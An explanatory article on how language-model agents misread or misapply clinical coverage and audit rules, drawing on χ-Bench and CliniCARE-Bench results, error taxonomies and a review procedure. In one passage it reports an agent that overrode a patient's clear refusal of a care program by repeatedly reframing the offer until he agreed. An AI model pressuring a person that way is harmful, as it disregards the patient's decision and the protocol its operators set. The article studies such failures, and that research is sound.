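# Clinical reasoning errors by language-model agents: misreading a rule versus misapplying it

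## Judging a patient's case against a written rule

Many health care decisions depend on comparing a patient's record with a written rule. An insurer checks a request for a scan against its coverage policy, and a hospital checks whether its staff treated a patient with sepsis as the protocol requires. Nurses, physicians and administrators do most of this work, but researchers now test language-model agents on it. These agents are programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a record search or a document reader. They often decide wrongly. Some errors are misreadings, in which the agent gets the content of the rule wrong. Others are misapplications, in which the agent has the right rule and the relevant facts but still misjudges the patient's case. The difference matters because clearer rule text does little to help an agent that had already read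 the rule correctly.

### Prior authorization, utilization review and audit

Prior authorization is the approval an insurer requires before a patient receives a treatment. A doctor orders an MRI scan, a specialty drug or an operation, and the clinic's staff send the insurer documents to justify the order. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research group KFF, insurers refused 7.7% of that year's requests in full or in part. These figures cover only Medicare Advantage, the privately run branch of Medicare, which is the public insurance for older and disabled Americans. In January 2026 the government began a pilot in six states that tests AI, among other technologies, for prior authorization in traditional Medicare.

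Insurers assess care through utilization review. *Utilization Review of Health Care Services* (Klarqvist, 2024), a guide to Minnesota law, describes it as an evaluation, by someone other than the patient's own provider, of whether a service is necessary, appropriate and effective. Prior authorization takes place before the service; other reviews take place once the patient is in hospital. Minnesota requires reviewers to use written clinical criteria where a decision needs them, and practicing physicians must help write those criteria. The reviewer then authorizes the service or issues an "adverse determination", a term that also covers approval of something less intensive than the doctor ordered.

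Under *Prior Authorization API*, guidance from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, insurers covered by the federal rule must approve a request and state when the approval ends, deny it with a specific reason, or ask for the additional information they need. The third option is a deferral, in which the reviewer does not decide because evidence is missing or supports more than one reading.

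Clinical audit reviews care that patients have already received. HQIP, which oversees Britain's national audits, explains in *What is clinical audit?* (2026) that research finds out which treatments work best, while audit checks whether clinicians are giving the care that agreed standards call for. A full audit is a cycle in which a hospital measures its care, changes its practice and measures again. So far, agents have taken on a narrower job within that cycle, reading one patient's record to decide whether a standard was met or an event occurred.

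### What the governing document contains

The governing document is the text whose rules decide the case. It may be a coverage policy, which sets out what an insurer pays for, or a hospital protocol, which binds the staff of one institution. It can also be a professional guideline from a medical society or similar body, such as KDIGO, which publishes the standard criteria for kidney injury. A fourth type is the quality measure, which defines proper care for reporting purposes, as the US government's SEP-1 does for sepsis. Each of these documents can be broken down into criteria, which are single conditions that a case meets, fails, or cannot be shown to meet.

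Medicare's rule on lung-cancer screening is short enough to take in whole. Under CMS's *Lung Cancer Screening with Low Dose Computed Tomography (LDCT)* (2022), Medicare covers a yearly scan for a person who is aged 50 to 77, has no symptoms of lung cancer, has smoked at least 20 pack-years, either still smokes or quit within the last 15 years, and has an order for the scan. (The policy adds conditions on counseling before the first scan, and on the radiologist and the facility.)

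The 20 pack-years are a threshold. One pack-year is a pack of 20 cigarettes a day for a year, so a patient who smokes half a pack a day takes 40 years to reach it. The 15 years since quitting are a time window, so a patient who stopped in 2008 falls outside it in 2026, however much they smoked before.

A roll-up rule is the instruction for combining criteria. Here the patient must meet all five, but the smoking-status criterion contains an "or", so current smokers and recent quitters both meet it. A reader who took "all" as "any" would treat every Medicare member between 50 and 77 as eligible for the scan.

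Some rules do not apply to certain patients. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes an audit question on whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. The test is whether creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, rises to at least 0.3 mg/dL above the patient's baseline or at least 1.5 times the baseline. With a baseline of 1.0 mg/dL, a reading of 1.3 is enough. These thresholds do not apply to patients on long-term dialysis, because their creatinine level no longer reflects their own kidneys. A rule also defines the baseline. It is the lowest value from 3 to 12 months before admission or, if there is none, the value at admission. If that is missing too, an estimate is used, provided the record documents chronic kidney disease.

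Rules also change. Medicare's earlier criteria, in CMS's *Screening for Lung Cancer with Low Dose Computed Tomography (LDCT)*, required patients to be at least 55 and have at least 30 pack-years. A 52-year-old smoker with 22 pack-years does not meet them but meets the criteria that took effect in February 2022, so an agent can read an old document correctly and still reach the wrong answer.

### From the record to a decision

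Take a 66-year-old man on Medicare whose doctor orders a lung-screening scan in March 2026. Whoever judges the case, a nurse or an agent, has to get through these steps:

1. Find the governing document, in the version that applies on the date of the scan.
2. Read its criteria and its roll-up rule.
3. Gather the evidence. The man's age and the order are easy to look up. His smoking history sits in a clinic note: a pack a day for 30 years, stopped in 2014.
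4. Judge each criterion. Thirty pack-years clear the threshold of 20, and 12 years since quitting fall inside the window of 15.
5. Combine the judgments. He has no symptoms, so he meets all five.
6. Decide, or defer.
7. Record the reasons, with the policy passage and the chart entry behind each one.

If the note had described him only as a former heavy smoker, the reviewer would not know his pack-years or quitting date and should ask the clinic for them. The reviewer has to defer only when a missing fact could still change the result. Under an "all of these" rule, one clear failure decides the result whatever else is unknown, and under an "any of these" rule, one clear pass does.

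Some rules demand more evidence for one answer than for the other. In the kidney audit, a single creatinine value in the 48 hours can establish an injury, but ruling one out takes at least two values, because a single normal reading may have missed the peak. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026), a plain-language companion to the paper, describes a harder case. A patient with cirrhosis, a scarred and failing liver, came into hospital confused, and the question was whether the record established what had triggered the episode. The record contained plausible triggers, including a medication the patient had stopped taking. But the patient also had fluid in the abdomen, which can develop a dangerous infection, and nobody had sampled it. Now that the admission is over, such an infection can't be confirmed or ruled out as the trigger, so the defensible verdict is that the data are lacking.

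At an insurer, several people share these steps. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-stage workflow that starts with intake and triage. A nurse then reviews the case against the clinical criteria and can approve it, put it on hold for more information or pass it to a physician, but cannot deny it. The physician may hold a "peer-to-peer" call with the requesting doctor. After a 12-point check, the insurer makes a formal determination and then sends a letter with the decision.

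### Agents and harnesses

In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani quotes the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model proposes an action, such as a search for creatinine results, then software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the loop, supplies the tools and instructions, and manages the context, which is the text the model receives at each step. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google built the harnesses Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI for their own models, while other harnesses, such as OpenClaw, accept models from many developers.

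A test score therefore reflects both the model and its harness. It is unclear how much the harness matters. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 completed 24.4% of tasks in Claude Code and 17.3% in OpenClaw, but 75 tasks are too few to firmly establish a difference. When Chatrath and colleagues changed the harness but kept the model the same, accuracy changed no more than chance would explain.

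### χ-Bench: whole workflows in a simulated insurer and clinic

χ-Bench (the letter is chi) appeared in May 2026 from the company Actava AI and a group of academic and hospital partners. It has 75 tasks set in US managed care, split equally between the clinic's side of prior authorization, the insurer's utilization review, and care management, in which a nurse phones high-risk patients and draws up care plans. The agent works in a simulator of 20 healthcare applications, which it operates through 87 tools, and it has a handbook of 1,290 documents. Chen and colleagues developed the handbook with clinicians and managers at Johns Hopkins Medicine and included anonymized policies from real institutions. The patients are synthetic. A language model drafted the cases, and human annotators and clinicians then worked through and corrected them.

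The utilization-review tasks closely follow the structure of a real determination. Each criterion includes the policy's own wording, a citation to the exact section, the relevant chart facts, and a roll-up rule of "all items" or "any item". A case has nine criteria on average and as many as 50. Of the 25 cases, ten should end in denial, nine in approval, and five on hold for more information. In the remaining case, the service needs no coverage decision.

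Chen and colleagues tested 30 combinations of harness and model, three times on each task. The best, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, completed 28.0% of tasks on an average attempt and 18.7% on all three attempts. When two of the stronger combinations had to work through all 25 cases of a domain in a single session, the success rate fell to 3.8%.

These figures are harsher than a count of wrong decisions would be. A run passes only if the final status, the routing, the verdict on each criterion and the required letters are all correct, and a second language model, acting as judge, accepts the reasoning and its citations. The overall score also includes care management, where much of the difficulty lies in talking to reluctant patients. On utilization review alone, the closest match to judging a case against a rule, the best combination completed 41.3%. Chen and colleagues have not yet measured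 how well skilled people would do on the full set.

### CliniCARE-Bench: audit questions on real hospital records

CliniCARE-Bench, which the company Scale AI published with academic partners in August 2026, leaves out most of the paperwork and requires the agent to give a verdict. Clinicians developed 25 audit questions across 14 specialties, and Chatrath and colleagues applied each to 30 patients, for 750 cases. The records come from MIMIC-IV, a de-identified database from one large American teaching hospital. An agent can look up one patient at a time, run calculations, and search a collection of policy documents. The collection is the same for every case, so the agent has to work out which document governs. It answers yes, no, "Indeterminate: Lack of Data" or "Indeterminate: Medically Ambiguous". The ambiguous verdict is for cases where the evidence is present but supports more than one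 defensible reading.

Accuracy across 16 systems ranged from 65.3% for Qwen 3.7 Plus to 76.1% for GPT-5.5. The paper uses "system" to mean a model together with its harness, instructions and tools. The clinicians had also listed forbidden shortcuts for each question, such as inferring a diagnosis from an administrative code alone. Counting only correct verdicts reached without these shortcuts lowered the scores by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points.

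The answer key should be treated with some caution because it came mostly from language models. Three of them (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judged every case using the full decision rules, and the majority verdict became the reference. They were unanimous on 556 cases and split two to one on 183. The remaining 11, on which they gave three different verdicts, went to clinicians. In a check on 75 cases, the reference matched the clinician's verdict in 64 of the 70 that had a majority. That is respectable, given that two clinicians who reviewed the same 25 cases agreed only 80% of the time. But the clinicians worked from the models' reports and did not search the records themselves, so they would probably also have missed any fact that all three models overlooked. GPT-5.5, the top scorer, also helped to write the key, which may slightly inflate its score. Errors in the key may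 account for some of the gap between 76% and a perfect score.

χ-Bench tested Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. CliniCARE-Bench included slightly newer models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since, so both sets of scores are best read as a record of what agents could do in the spring and summer of 2026.

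## How the two errors differ and how to tell them apart

A wrong denial looks much the same whether the agent misunderstood the policy or misjudged the patient. Telling the two errors apart requires a definition of each, a record of what the agent did and, in many cases, a second run. χ-Bench is a useful starting point because its creators sorted thousands of failed runs by type of error.

### Definitions and boundary rules

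Chen and colleagues distinguish misreading a criterion, where the agent gets the rule text wrong, from misapplying it, where the agent "applies the correct rule or evidence to the case incorrectly".

The paper's appendix narrows both definitions. A misreading is a literal misreading of a criterion that the agent has cited correctly, so the agent must have found the right passage first. In a misapplication, the agent cites the right criterion but makes a wrong medical or protocol judgment. The error must also be evident in the agent's own account, which must explicitly mention the relevant facts.

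A misapplication should require both the correct rule and the relevant evidence. "Correct rule or evidence" is too loose because, taken literally, it includes an agent that has the right facts but the wrong rule, and so has misread something.

Chen and colleagues also distinguished the two errors from related ones, such as hallucination. A hallucination is a statement that contradicts what the agent could plainly read, or that has no support in it. It still counts as a hallucination however much the agent argues around it, for example if the agent invents a normal lab result and then reasons flawlessly from it.

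A wrong citation and a misreading both fall under the paper's broad category of policy compliance, but they have separate labels. The agent may understand the criterion and still give the wrong section number. If the section does not exist, the error counts as a hallucination.

Chen and colleagues classify missed evidence as a workflow completion error, along with skipped steps and cases closed too early, because the agent left part of the work undone. If the agent mentions a fact that undermines its conclusion but keeps the conclusion anyway, they call the error an ignored clinical condition and count it as faulty clinical reasoning, alongside misapplication.

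Some errors are still hard to classify. If an agent is given creatinine values of 0.9 and 1.25 and writes that the difference is 0.25, its input contradicts that statement. Taken literally, the boundary rule makes this a hallucination, though most people would call it a slip in applying the clinical rule. Chen and colleagues also classify as a clinical reasoning error any run in which the agent's account supports one action and the agent takes another, even though the agent may have judged the patient correctly and then selected the wrong action by mistake.

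### One patient, four wrong answers

In the kidney audit from CliniCARE-Bench, different errors can easily produce the same verdict. The test is whether creatinine reaches at least 0.3 mg/dL above baseline or at least 1.5 times baseline within 48 hours after a CT scan. The baseline comes from 3 to 12 months before admission if possible, and otherwise from admission itself. Chatrath and colleagues add that the reviewer must check every value in the 48 hours, not only the first.

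Take an invented patient who is not on dialysis and has four creatinine readings:

| When | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Above 0.9 | Multiple of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months before admission | 0.9 | – | – |
| At admission | 1.1 | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| 12 hours after the scan | 1.15 | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| 30 hours after the scan | 1.25 | 0.35 | 1.39 |

The baseline is 0.9, because that reading falls inside the 3-to-12-month window. The thresholds are therefore 1.2 (0.9 plus 0.3) and 1.35 (0.9 times 1.5). The last reading reaches 1.2 but not 1.35. Meeting one threshold is enough, so the correct answer is Yes.

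One agent answers No because it misreads "or" as "and". It retrieves all four values, picks the right baseline and does the arithmetic correctly, then reports that the patient met only one of two required conditions. For any baseline above 0.6 mg/dL, 1.5 times the baseline is higher than the baseline plus 0.3, so requiring both conditions makes the 0.3 threshold irrelevant for most adults. A patient with a baseline of 2.0 would have to reach 3.0 before this agent found an injury, when 2.3 is enough.

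A different agent quotes the whole rule correctly, including the part about the baseline, but then measures the rise from 1.1. It gets a rise of 0.15, to 1.14 times the supposed baseline, and answers No. This error is a misapplication because the agent had both the rule and the 0.9 but failed to use 0.9 as the baseline.

An agent may also miss the 0.9 reading because it searches only the current admission. Under the rule, it then uses the admission value, subtracts 1.1 from 1.25, gets 0.15 and answers No. This error is missed evidence, because the agent read the rule correctly and applied it correctly to the facts it had.

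Finally, an agent may calculate the rise of 0.35, notice that it exceeds 0.3, and dismiss it as trivial. The rule has no exception for small rises. Many doctors would not worry much about a creatinine of 1.25, but the question was whether the patient met the criteria. This is also a misapplication, though a very different one from using the wrong number in the subtraction.

The agent that found the 0.9 but subtracted from 1.1 and the agent that never found the 0.9 could write identical reports: baseline 1.1, peak 1.25, rise 0.15, no injury. Only the log of tool calls shows whether a lab search returned the 0.9. CliniCARE-Bench logs every retrieval and calculation, so a reviewer can check which error occurred, but an insurer that kept only the agent's final letter could not.

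Logs show which passages the agent opened and quoted, but an agent can copy a sentence without understanding it, and a model's explanation does not always match how it reached its answer. In those cases, it helps to change something and run the agent again.

### The substitution test

In a substitution test, the tester reruns the case with the correct rule supplied, then with the correct evidence supplied, then with both. If the rule alone repairs the decision, the agent had misread it. If the evidence alone repairs the decision, the agent had missed something in the record. If the agent is still wrong with both in front of it, the fault lies in the application. These are the verdicts to expect for the kidney patient, where Yes is correct and each agent has made only one error:

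| What the agent did | With the correct rule | With the correct evidence | With both | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read "or" as "and" | Yes | No | Yes | Misreading |
| Subtracted from 1.1 despite having the 0.9 | No | No | No | Misapplication |
| Never retrieved the 0.9 | No | Yes | Yes | Missed evidence |
| Dismissed the rise of 0.35 | No | No | No | Misapplication |

The tester has to decide how to supply the rule. Giving the agent the original passage again may not help, since the agent has already misread it. The tester can instead restate the rule as "Either threshold is enough on its own." But a restatement can include part of the application. "Answer Yes if any value after the scan is 1.2 or higher" would probably correct all four decisions whether the agent had misread the rule or misapplied it, so the tester would not learn which error occurred.

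One safeguard is to keep the patient's facts out of the supplied rule and the rule's terms out of the supplied evidence. The evidence would then list dated creatinine values, without a line reading "baseline: 0.9". Even so, a fair restatement of the rule, such as "Use the admission value only if there is no value from 3 to 12 months before", can still give a strong hint to the agent that subtracted from 1.1.

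CliniCARE-Bench's wording makes a partial substitution of this kind. The question tells agents how to choose the baseline, so a wrong baseline in this audit is harder to blame on a rule the agent never saw. The question names the KDIGO criteria but doesn't state the thresholds, so the agent has to get the 0.3, the 1.5 and the "or" that joins them from the policy documents or from memory. Experiments that withhold or supply whole policy documents apply the same idea more coarsely, because they change many rules at once.

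An agent also uses rules to decide what to look for. It may have missed the 0.9 because it did not know that earlier readings mattered. In that case, when it is given the correct rule, it searches the months before admission and finds the value. The rerun with the rule then corrects an error that looked like missed evidence. The test has still worked, because the agent failed to search as a result of misunderstanding the rule.

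The errors are harder to tell apart when an agent makes several on one case. If it reads "or" as "and" and also misses the 0.9, only the rerun with both the rule and the evidence produces a Yes. A tester who skipped that rerun would wrongly conclude that the agent could not apply the rule. If the agent reads "or" as "and" and also keeps subtracting from 1.1, all three reruns produce a No, and the misapplication hides the misreading. Chen and colleagues gave each failed run a single label, which cannot record such combinations.

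An agent that retrieves only the 12-hour value and answers No has also made two errors. It missed the later reading, and it answered No based on one value when the audit requires two. If the agent is given the full list of readings, it answers Yes. This hides the second error, which is likely to recur with the next patient who has only one reading.

Errors can cancel out. An agent that misremembers the threshold as 0.1 and subtracts from 1.1 will correctly answer Yes, so nobody will rerun the case and find the errors.

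Chance can also make a decision look repaired. Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times each on 148 cases, a set with more than the usual share of cases that call for deferral. Each system got 17% to 24% of the cases right on at least one attempt and wrong on at least one other, though nothing changed between attempts. A single successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that a hint helped. If an agent gets a case right a third of the time anyway, a useless hint will seem to repair the decision in one rerun out of three. Repeating each version several times, including one with nothing supplied, helps separate a real effect from luck. That agent would get five out of five right by luck in only one of every 243 sets of five runs.

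On a further 14% to 21% of cases, all three attempts gave the same wrong verdict. These cases suit the test better because a change from a stable No to a stable Yes is hard to attribute to chance. But an agent could get the kidney patient's case wrong three times for three different reasons, so the tester needs to read the logs of the original runs as well as count the verdicts.

### How clinical-trial researchers classify the same errors

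Matching patients to clinical trials is a very similar task. To be eligible, a patient must meet all of a trial's inclusion criteria and none of its exclusion criteria. *Cohort Discovery* (Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) surveys the use of language models for this work and proposes a taxonomy of the models' errors, partly because the categories in earlier studies overlapped.

The first group, information isolation errors, consists of mistakes in extracting information from the patient's data or the trial's criteria. A model may miss a diagnosis, misread a unit or time period, or overlook a "not". In another group, reasoning errors, the model fails to draw a conclusion that an expert would draw from the same data, contradicts information in its prompt, or makes a decision even though the criterion requires something that is missing, such as an expert's opinion. In the remaining group,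 inconsistency errors, the model's answer does not match its explanation.

In the kidney audit, this taxonomy would most naturally group the agent that read "or" as "and" with the agent that never found the 0.9, since both failed to extract something. That is a drawback for anyone trying to fix them, because clearer rule text might help the first agent, while the second needs a better search. Subtracting from 1.1 would be a reasoning error. Dismissing the rise could also be a reasoning error, or an inconsistency if the agent's explanation stated that the patient had met the threshold.

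The trial-matching scheme has an advantage over χ-Bench's because its inconsistency errors include correct answers with wrong explanations, which an analysis of failed runs will always miss. The agent whose two errors canceled out would fall into this category.

Ghosh and colleagues also question whether reading errors and reasoning errors are as separate as some earlier work assumed. One earlier scheme listed poor reading comprehension as its own type of error, but they point out that these failures arise when a model ignores the text it was given and "reasons" from what it learned in training.

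This could happen in the kidney audit. KDIGO's published definition requires the rise of 0.3 to occur within 48 hours, whereas CliniCARE-Bench measures it from the baseline, which may be months old. An agent that applied KDIGO's definition correctly from memory would find no rise of 0.3 within 48 hours of the scan and no reading at 1.5 times baseline, so it would answer No. This error counts as a misreading because the agent used the wrong rule for this audit, but the cause is that it barely read the text. A tester must therefore settle which rule governs before supplying the "correct" one.

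### Kant, Reason and Hart

The distinction between having a rule and applying it is much older than language models. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant defined judgment as "the capacity to subsume under rules" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*), which means recognizing that a rule covers something. Kant observed that a physician may know enough medical rules to teach the subject thoroughly and still stumble when applying them, either because the physician lacks the natural ability to see whether a case falls under a rule or because the physician has not had enough practice with examples and real cases.

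Kant also argued that more rules would not help, because any instruction for applying a rule is itself a rule that someone must apply. If the agent that subtracted from 1.1 is told to "use the baseline as the rule defines it", it must still recognize the 0.9 as that baseline. The argument is weaker for purely numerical criteria, since a short program can find the lowest creatinine value between two dates, and stronger for criteria that depend on whether a change in medication was intentional.

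James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents, drew a similar distinction between the errors people make at work. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, he adopted the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's division of performance into skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* divides rule-based failures into "misapplication of good rules" and "application of bad rules".

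The agent that read "or" as "and" is competently applying a bad rule. A person misapplies a good rule by using it in a situation that resembles those where it has worked before but differs in a way that matters. Reason calls a sign that the rule does not fit a "countersign". In the kidney audit, long-term dialysis is a countersign, so an agent that notes the dialysis and applies the thresholds anyway has misapplied a good rule in Reason's sense. Reason's list also includes "rule strength", which means that the more often a rule has succeeded, the more readily people use it.

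Reason's headings do not exactly match misreading and misapplication. They concern the rules people already hold, and someone can learn a bad rule correctly from a bad source. An agent that correctly reads Medicare's superseded lung screening criteria and follows them applies a bad rule without misreading it. Reason's misapplication means using a rule where it does not fit, whereas the agent that dismissed a rise of 0.35 failed to use a rule that did fit.

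The scheme also includes slips, in which a person intends the right action but carries it out wrongly. *Exploring patterns of error in acute care using framework analysis*, a study of junior doctors, classifies leaving the tourniquet on a patient's arm after inserting a cannula as a slip, and ordering an electrocardiogram before checking the patient's airway as a rule-based mistake. When the doctors dealt with hospital systems, rule-based mistakes were the most common type of error, and often the doctor had misunderstood the purpose of a procedure or protocol.

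An agent that concludes Yes in its report but submits No as its verdict has made something like a slip. A simple automatic check can catch it because the report and the verdict disagree. Misreadings and misapplications are mistakes in Reason's sense. The action goes to plan, but the plan is wrong, and Reason considered such errors "much harder to detect than slips". Each of the four wrong answers on the kidney patient could come with a report that supports it, in which case the same check would miss the error.

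Even when people agree on a rule, someone still has to decide which situations it covers. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart makes this point in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he notes that situations do not come labeled as instances of a rule and that the rule cannot "step forward to claim its own instances".

It is often easy to tell whether a rule covers a case. In Hart's best-known example, a ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle or roller skates. Schauer (2008) describes how Hart separated the "core" of a rule from the "penumbra" of hard cases at its edge. Hart called this unsettled edge "open texture". Brian Bix, in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (1991), argues that Hart was mainly making a case about policy, that officials should apply rules in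 a way that leaves them some discretion, and that many readers have mistaken the idea for a theory of language.

### "Failed conservative treatment"

Open texture raises a serious objection to the distinction. Insurers often pay for an operation only after conservative treatment, such as physical therapy or injections, has failed. One χ-Bench task is a request to repair a 54-year-old man's torn shoulder tendon "after failed conservative management". Suppose a policy requires failed conservative management but doesn't define the phrase. A patient quit physical therapy after four weeks because it hurt, then had a steroid injection that helped for a month. An agent approves the operation, and a reviewer marks the approval as wrong.

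According to the objection, there is no answer to whether the agent misread "failed" or misjudged the patient, because understanding the phrase means knowing which patients it covers. On this view, there is no separate, earlier step of reading that could have gone right or wrong.

A case from χ-Bench's care-management tasks shows that the worry is real. The protocol treats a patient's first clear refusal of a care program as final, after limited clarification of the facts. A patient with kidney failure and diabetes told the agent that he was doing fine with his routine and that every program added paperwork. The agent took this for hesitation and kept reframing the offer until he agreed. Chen and colleagues classed the error as clinical reasoning, but one could as easily describe the agent as having too narrow an idea of what "clear refusal" means. (The benchmark adds a complication of its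 own. Its scoring gives no credit for disenrolling such a patient, although the protocol requires it.)

One way to tell the two errors apart is to ask whether the error can be described without mentioning the patient. "The agent thinks that 'failed' means 'tried'" is a complete description of a misreading, and an agent that made this error would approve everyone who has tried physical therapy, including those it cured. "The agent counted a canceled appointment as a session of therapy" refers to a particular patient's record, so it describes a misapplication. Vague phrases can produce either error.

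Vague phrases also have clear cases. In another χ-Bench task, a doctor requested a CT-based virtual view of the upper digestive tract instead of a conventional endoscopy. The doctor conceded during the call with the insurer that nobody had attempted an endoscopy under sedation or through the nose. An alternative that nobody has tried has not failed under any reading of "failed". Schauer reports that Hart criticized the legal realists for treating heavily litigated cases from the penumbra as typical of how law operates. Anyone who judged coverage rules only by the denials that reach an appeal would risk the same mistake.

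The objection is harder to answer when an agent's behavior is consistent. Suppose an agent always quotes the baseline rule correctly but always subtracts from the admission value. Its verdicts will match those of an agent that believes the admission value is the baseline, so the verdicts alone can't distinguish the two. It is also fair to doubt whether the first agent understands the rule it quotes. The substitution test offers a practical way to tell them apart, because a plain restatement of the rule should correct the second agent but not the first. If it corrects both, the choice of label matters little.

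Two competent reviewers could still disagree about patients like the one who gave up on physical therapy after four weeks, even if neither misread anything. Calling the agent's approval in his case a misreading or a misapplication then shows only that the agent disagreed with the answer key. The one healthcare worker who tried a sample of χ-Bench's tasks completed 13 of 15. Both failures involved interpreting policy, which could mean a misreading, a misapplication or a defensible difference of opinion.

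For cases like these, the gap is in the document, and its writers can narrow it. CliniCARE-Bench asks whether a patient left hospital with a "clinically significant" discrepancy in their medications, which is a very open-ended phrase. The clinicians who wrote the audit therefore listed what counts, including the omission of a long-term medication and an undocumented change of dose. If the record does not show whether a change was deliberate, the agent must escalate the item rather than guess.

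Disagreement among graders can show where such work is needed. Chatrath and colleagues had five language models grade the agents' investigations against the clinicians' lists of required and forbidden steps, and the graders' disagreements marked 16% of the items as contested. Independent experts had already flagged the most disputed items as underspecified, including one with an unstated time limit for narrowing a patient's antibiotics. Agreement on the remaining items is weaker evidence that their meaning is clear, since models can share a misunderstanding.

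If an insurer defines "failed conservative treatment" as six weeks of physical therapy without improvement, a patient who has had only four weeks does not meet the criterion. An agent that approves his operation because it thinks the policy requires only four weeks has misread the policy. An agent that knows the policy requires six weeks, but counts the two weeks he spent waiting for his first appointment as therapy, has misapplied it.

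## Labelling an agent's errors, and what the published counts show

A reviewer can diagnose one wrong decision from its log and a few reruns. To choose a remedy, a hospital or insurer needs to know which error its agent makes most often, so it must label many decisions in the same way and count the errors. Several research groups have published such counts, and where they separate the two errors, misapplication is usually more common. But the groups sorted errors in very different ways, and the largest study's method may have mislabeled many runs.

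### A procedure for reviewers

The reviewers start with a random sample of the agent's decisions. It should include correct decisions, because an agent can reach the right answer through two errors that cancel out. It should also include approvals. Clinics and patients complain about denials but rarely about approvals, so a sample built from complaints would miss most of the wrong approvals.

For each case, the reviewer first works out the right decision without seeing the agent's. The reviewer then replays the log, going through the agent's searches, the passages it opened and its calculations in order, and asks:

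1. Is the expected answer sound, and does the record contain enough to support it? If not, set the case aside.
2. Did the run finish? If the agent crashed or ran out of time, count the case separately.
3. Did the agent use the right governing document, in the right version? If not, the label is "wrong document".
4. Does the agent's account of the rule match the text, including the roll-up rule and any exceptions? If not, the error is a misreading.
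5. Did the agent retrieve and notice every fact the rule calls for? If not, the error is missed evidence.
6. Did the agent judge each criterion correctly and combine the results correctly? If not, the error is a misapplication.
7. Does the decision the agent submitted match its own conclusion? If not, the error is a slip.

The order of the questions matters because an early error often causes a later one. If a misread rule leads the agent to skip a search, a reviewer who asked about evidence first would label the error as missed evidence and might try to fix the search tool. The reviewer should count each case under the first question answered "no", so that the shares add up to 100%, but should also record every later "no". If the reviewer can't answer question 4 from the log, for example because the agent quoted the rule without explaining it, the reviewer can run the substitution test.

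Two people should label the cases independently, without knowing which model produced them. Chatrath and colleagues similarly hid the models' names when they gave clinicians three reports on each case, called Alpha, Beta and Gamma, in random order. The two labellers should calculate their agreement before discussing any disagreements, because afterwards they will agree on nearly everything.

### A sample of 200 decisions

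Suppose two reviewers examine 200 decisions and find that 50 are wrong:

| Error | Decisions | Share of the 50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misapplication | 30 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| Misreading | 12 | 24% | 14% to 37% |
| Missed evidence | 8 | 16% | 8% to 29% |

The interval gives the plausible range for a category's share of all the agent's wrong decisions, since the reviewers saw only 50 of them. Misapplication could account for anywhere from a little under half of the errors to nearly three-quarters. The hospital should still work on the application step first, because the gap between 30 and 12 is too large to attribute to chance. The sample is too small to show whether misreading is more common than missed evidence. To narrow the interval for misapplication to about seven points on either side, the reviewers would need about 200 wrong decisions, which at this error rate means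 reviewing 800 decisions in total.

These intervals account for chance in the sampling but not for mistakes in the labeling, so agreement between reviewers also matters. Suppose two reviewers give the same label to 40 of the 50 wrong decisions, or 80%. If they had assigned labels at random, in the proportions 60%, 24% and 16%, they would still agree on 44% of cases. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance (80 minus 44) by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance (100 minus 44), which gives 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

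Kappa is misleading when one label dominates, as "sound" will once the sample includes correct decisions. If each reviewer calls 95% of the decisions sound and they agree on 92%, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.16. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), a test of agents that search the medical literature, therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which handles this imbalance better. For the same two reviewers, AC1 would be 0.91. Chatrath and colleagues also used AC1 when their clinicians rated reports as sound or faulty, and found agreement of about 0.70.

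Reviewers can also disagree about the right decision itself. The two CliniCARE-Bench clinicians disagreed on a fifth of the cases they both reviewed (kappa 0.69). Some of the 50 "wrong" decisions in a sample like this one would probably be defensible.

### χ-Bench's 5,886 failed runs

The largest published count comes from χ-Bench, whose 30 combinations of harness and model failed 5,886 of their 6,750 runs. Chen and colleagues sorted these failures into seven categories:

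| Category | Prior authorization | Utilization review | Care management | All | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 463 | 568 | 1,052 | 2,083 | 35.4% |
| Unfinished workflow | 544 | 396 | 433 | 1,373 | 23.3% |
| Timed out, looped or refused | 417 | 195 | 309 | 921 | 15.6% |
| Misread criterion | 362 | 303 | 113 | 778 | 13.2% |
| Tool-use error | 147 | 333 | 147 | 627 | 10.7% |
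| Harness fault | 9 | 36 | 11 | 56 | 1.0% |
| Hallucination | 10 | 0 | 38 | 48 | 0.8% |

Clinical-reasoning failures outnumber misreadings by 2.7 to 1 overall, but most of the gap comes from care management, where the agent has to talk to patients. The ratio there is 9.3 to 1, compared with 1.9 to 1 in utilization review and 1.3 to 1 in prior authorization. Utilization review is the closest of the three to judging a case against a rule, so an insurer that wants to know why its coverage agent fails should use the utilization-review figures rather than the total.

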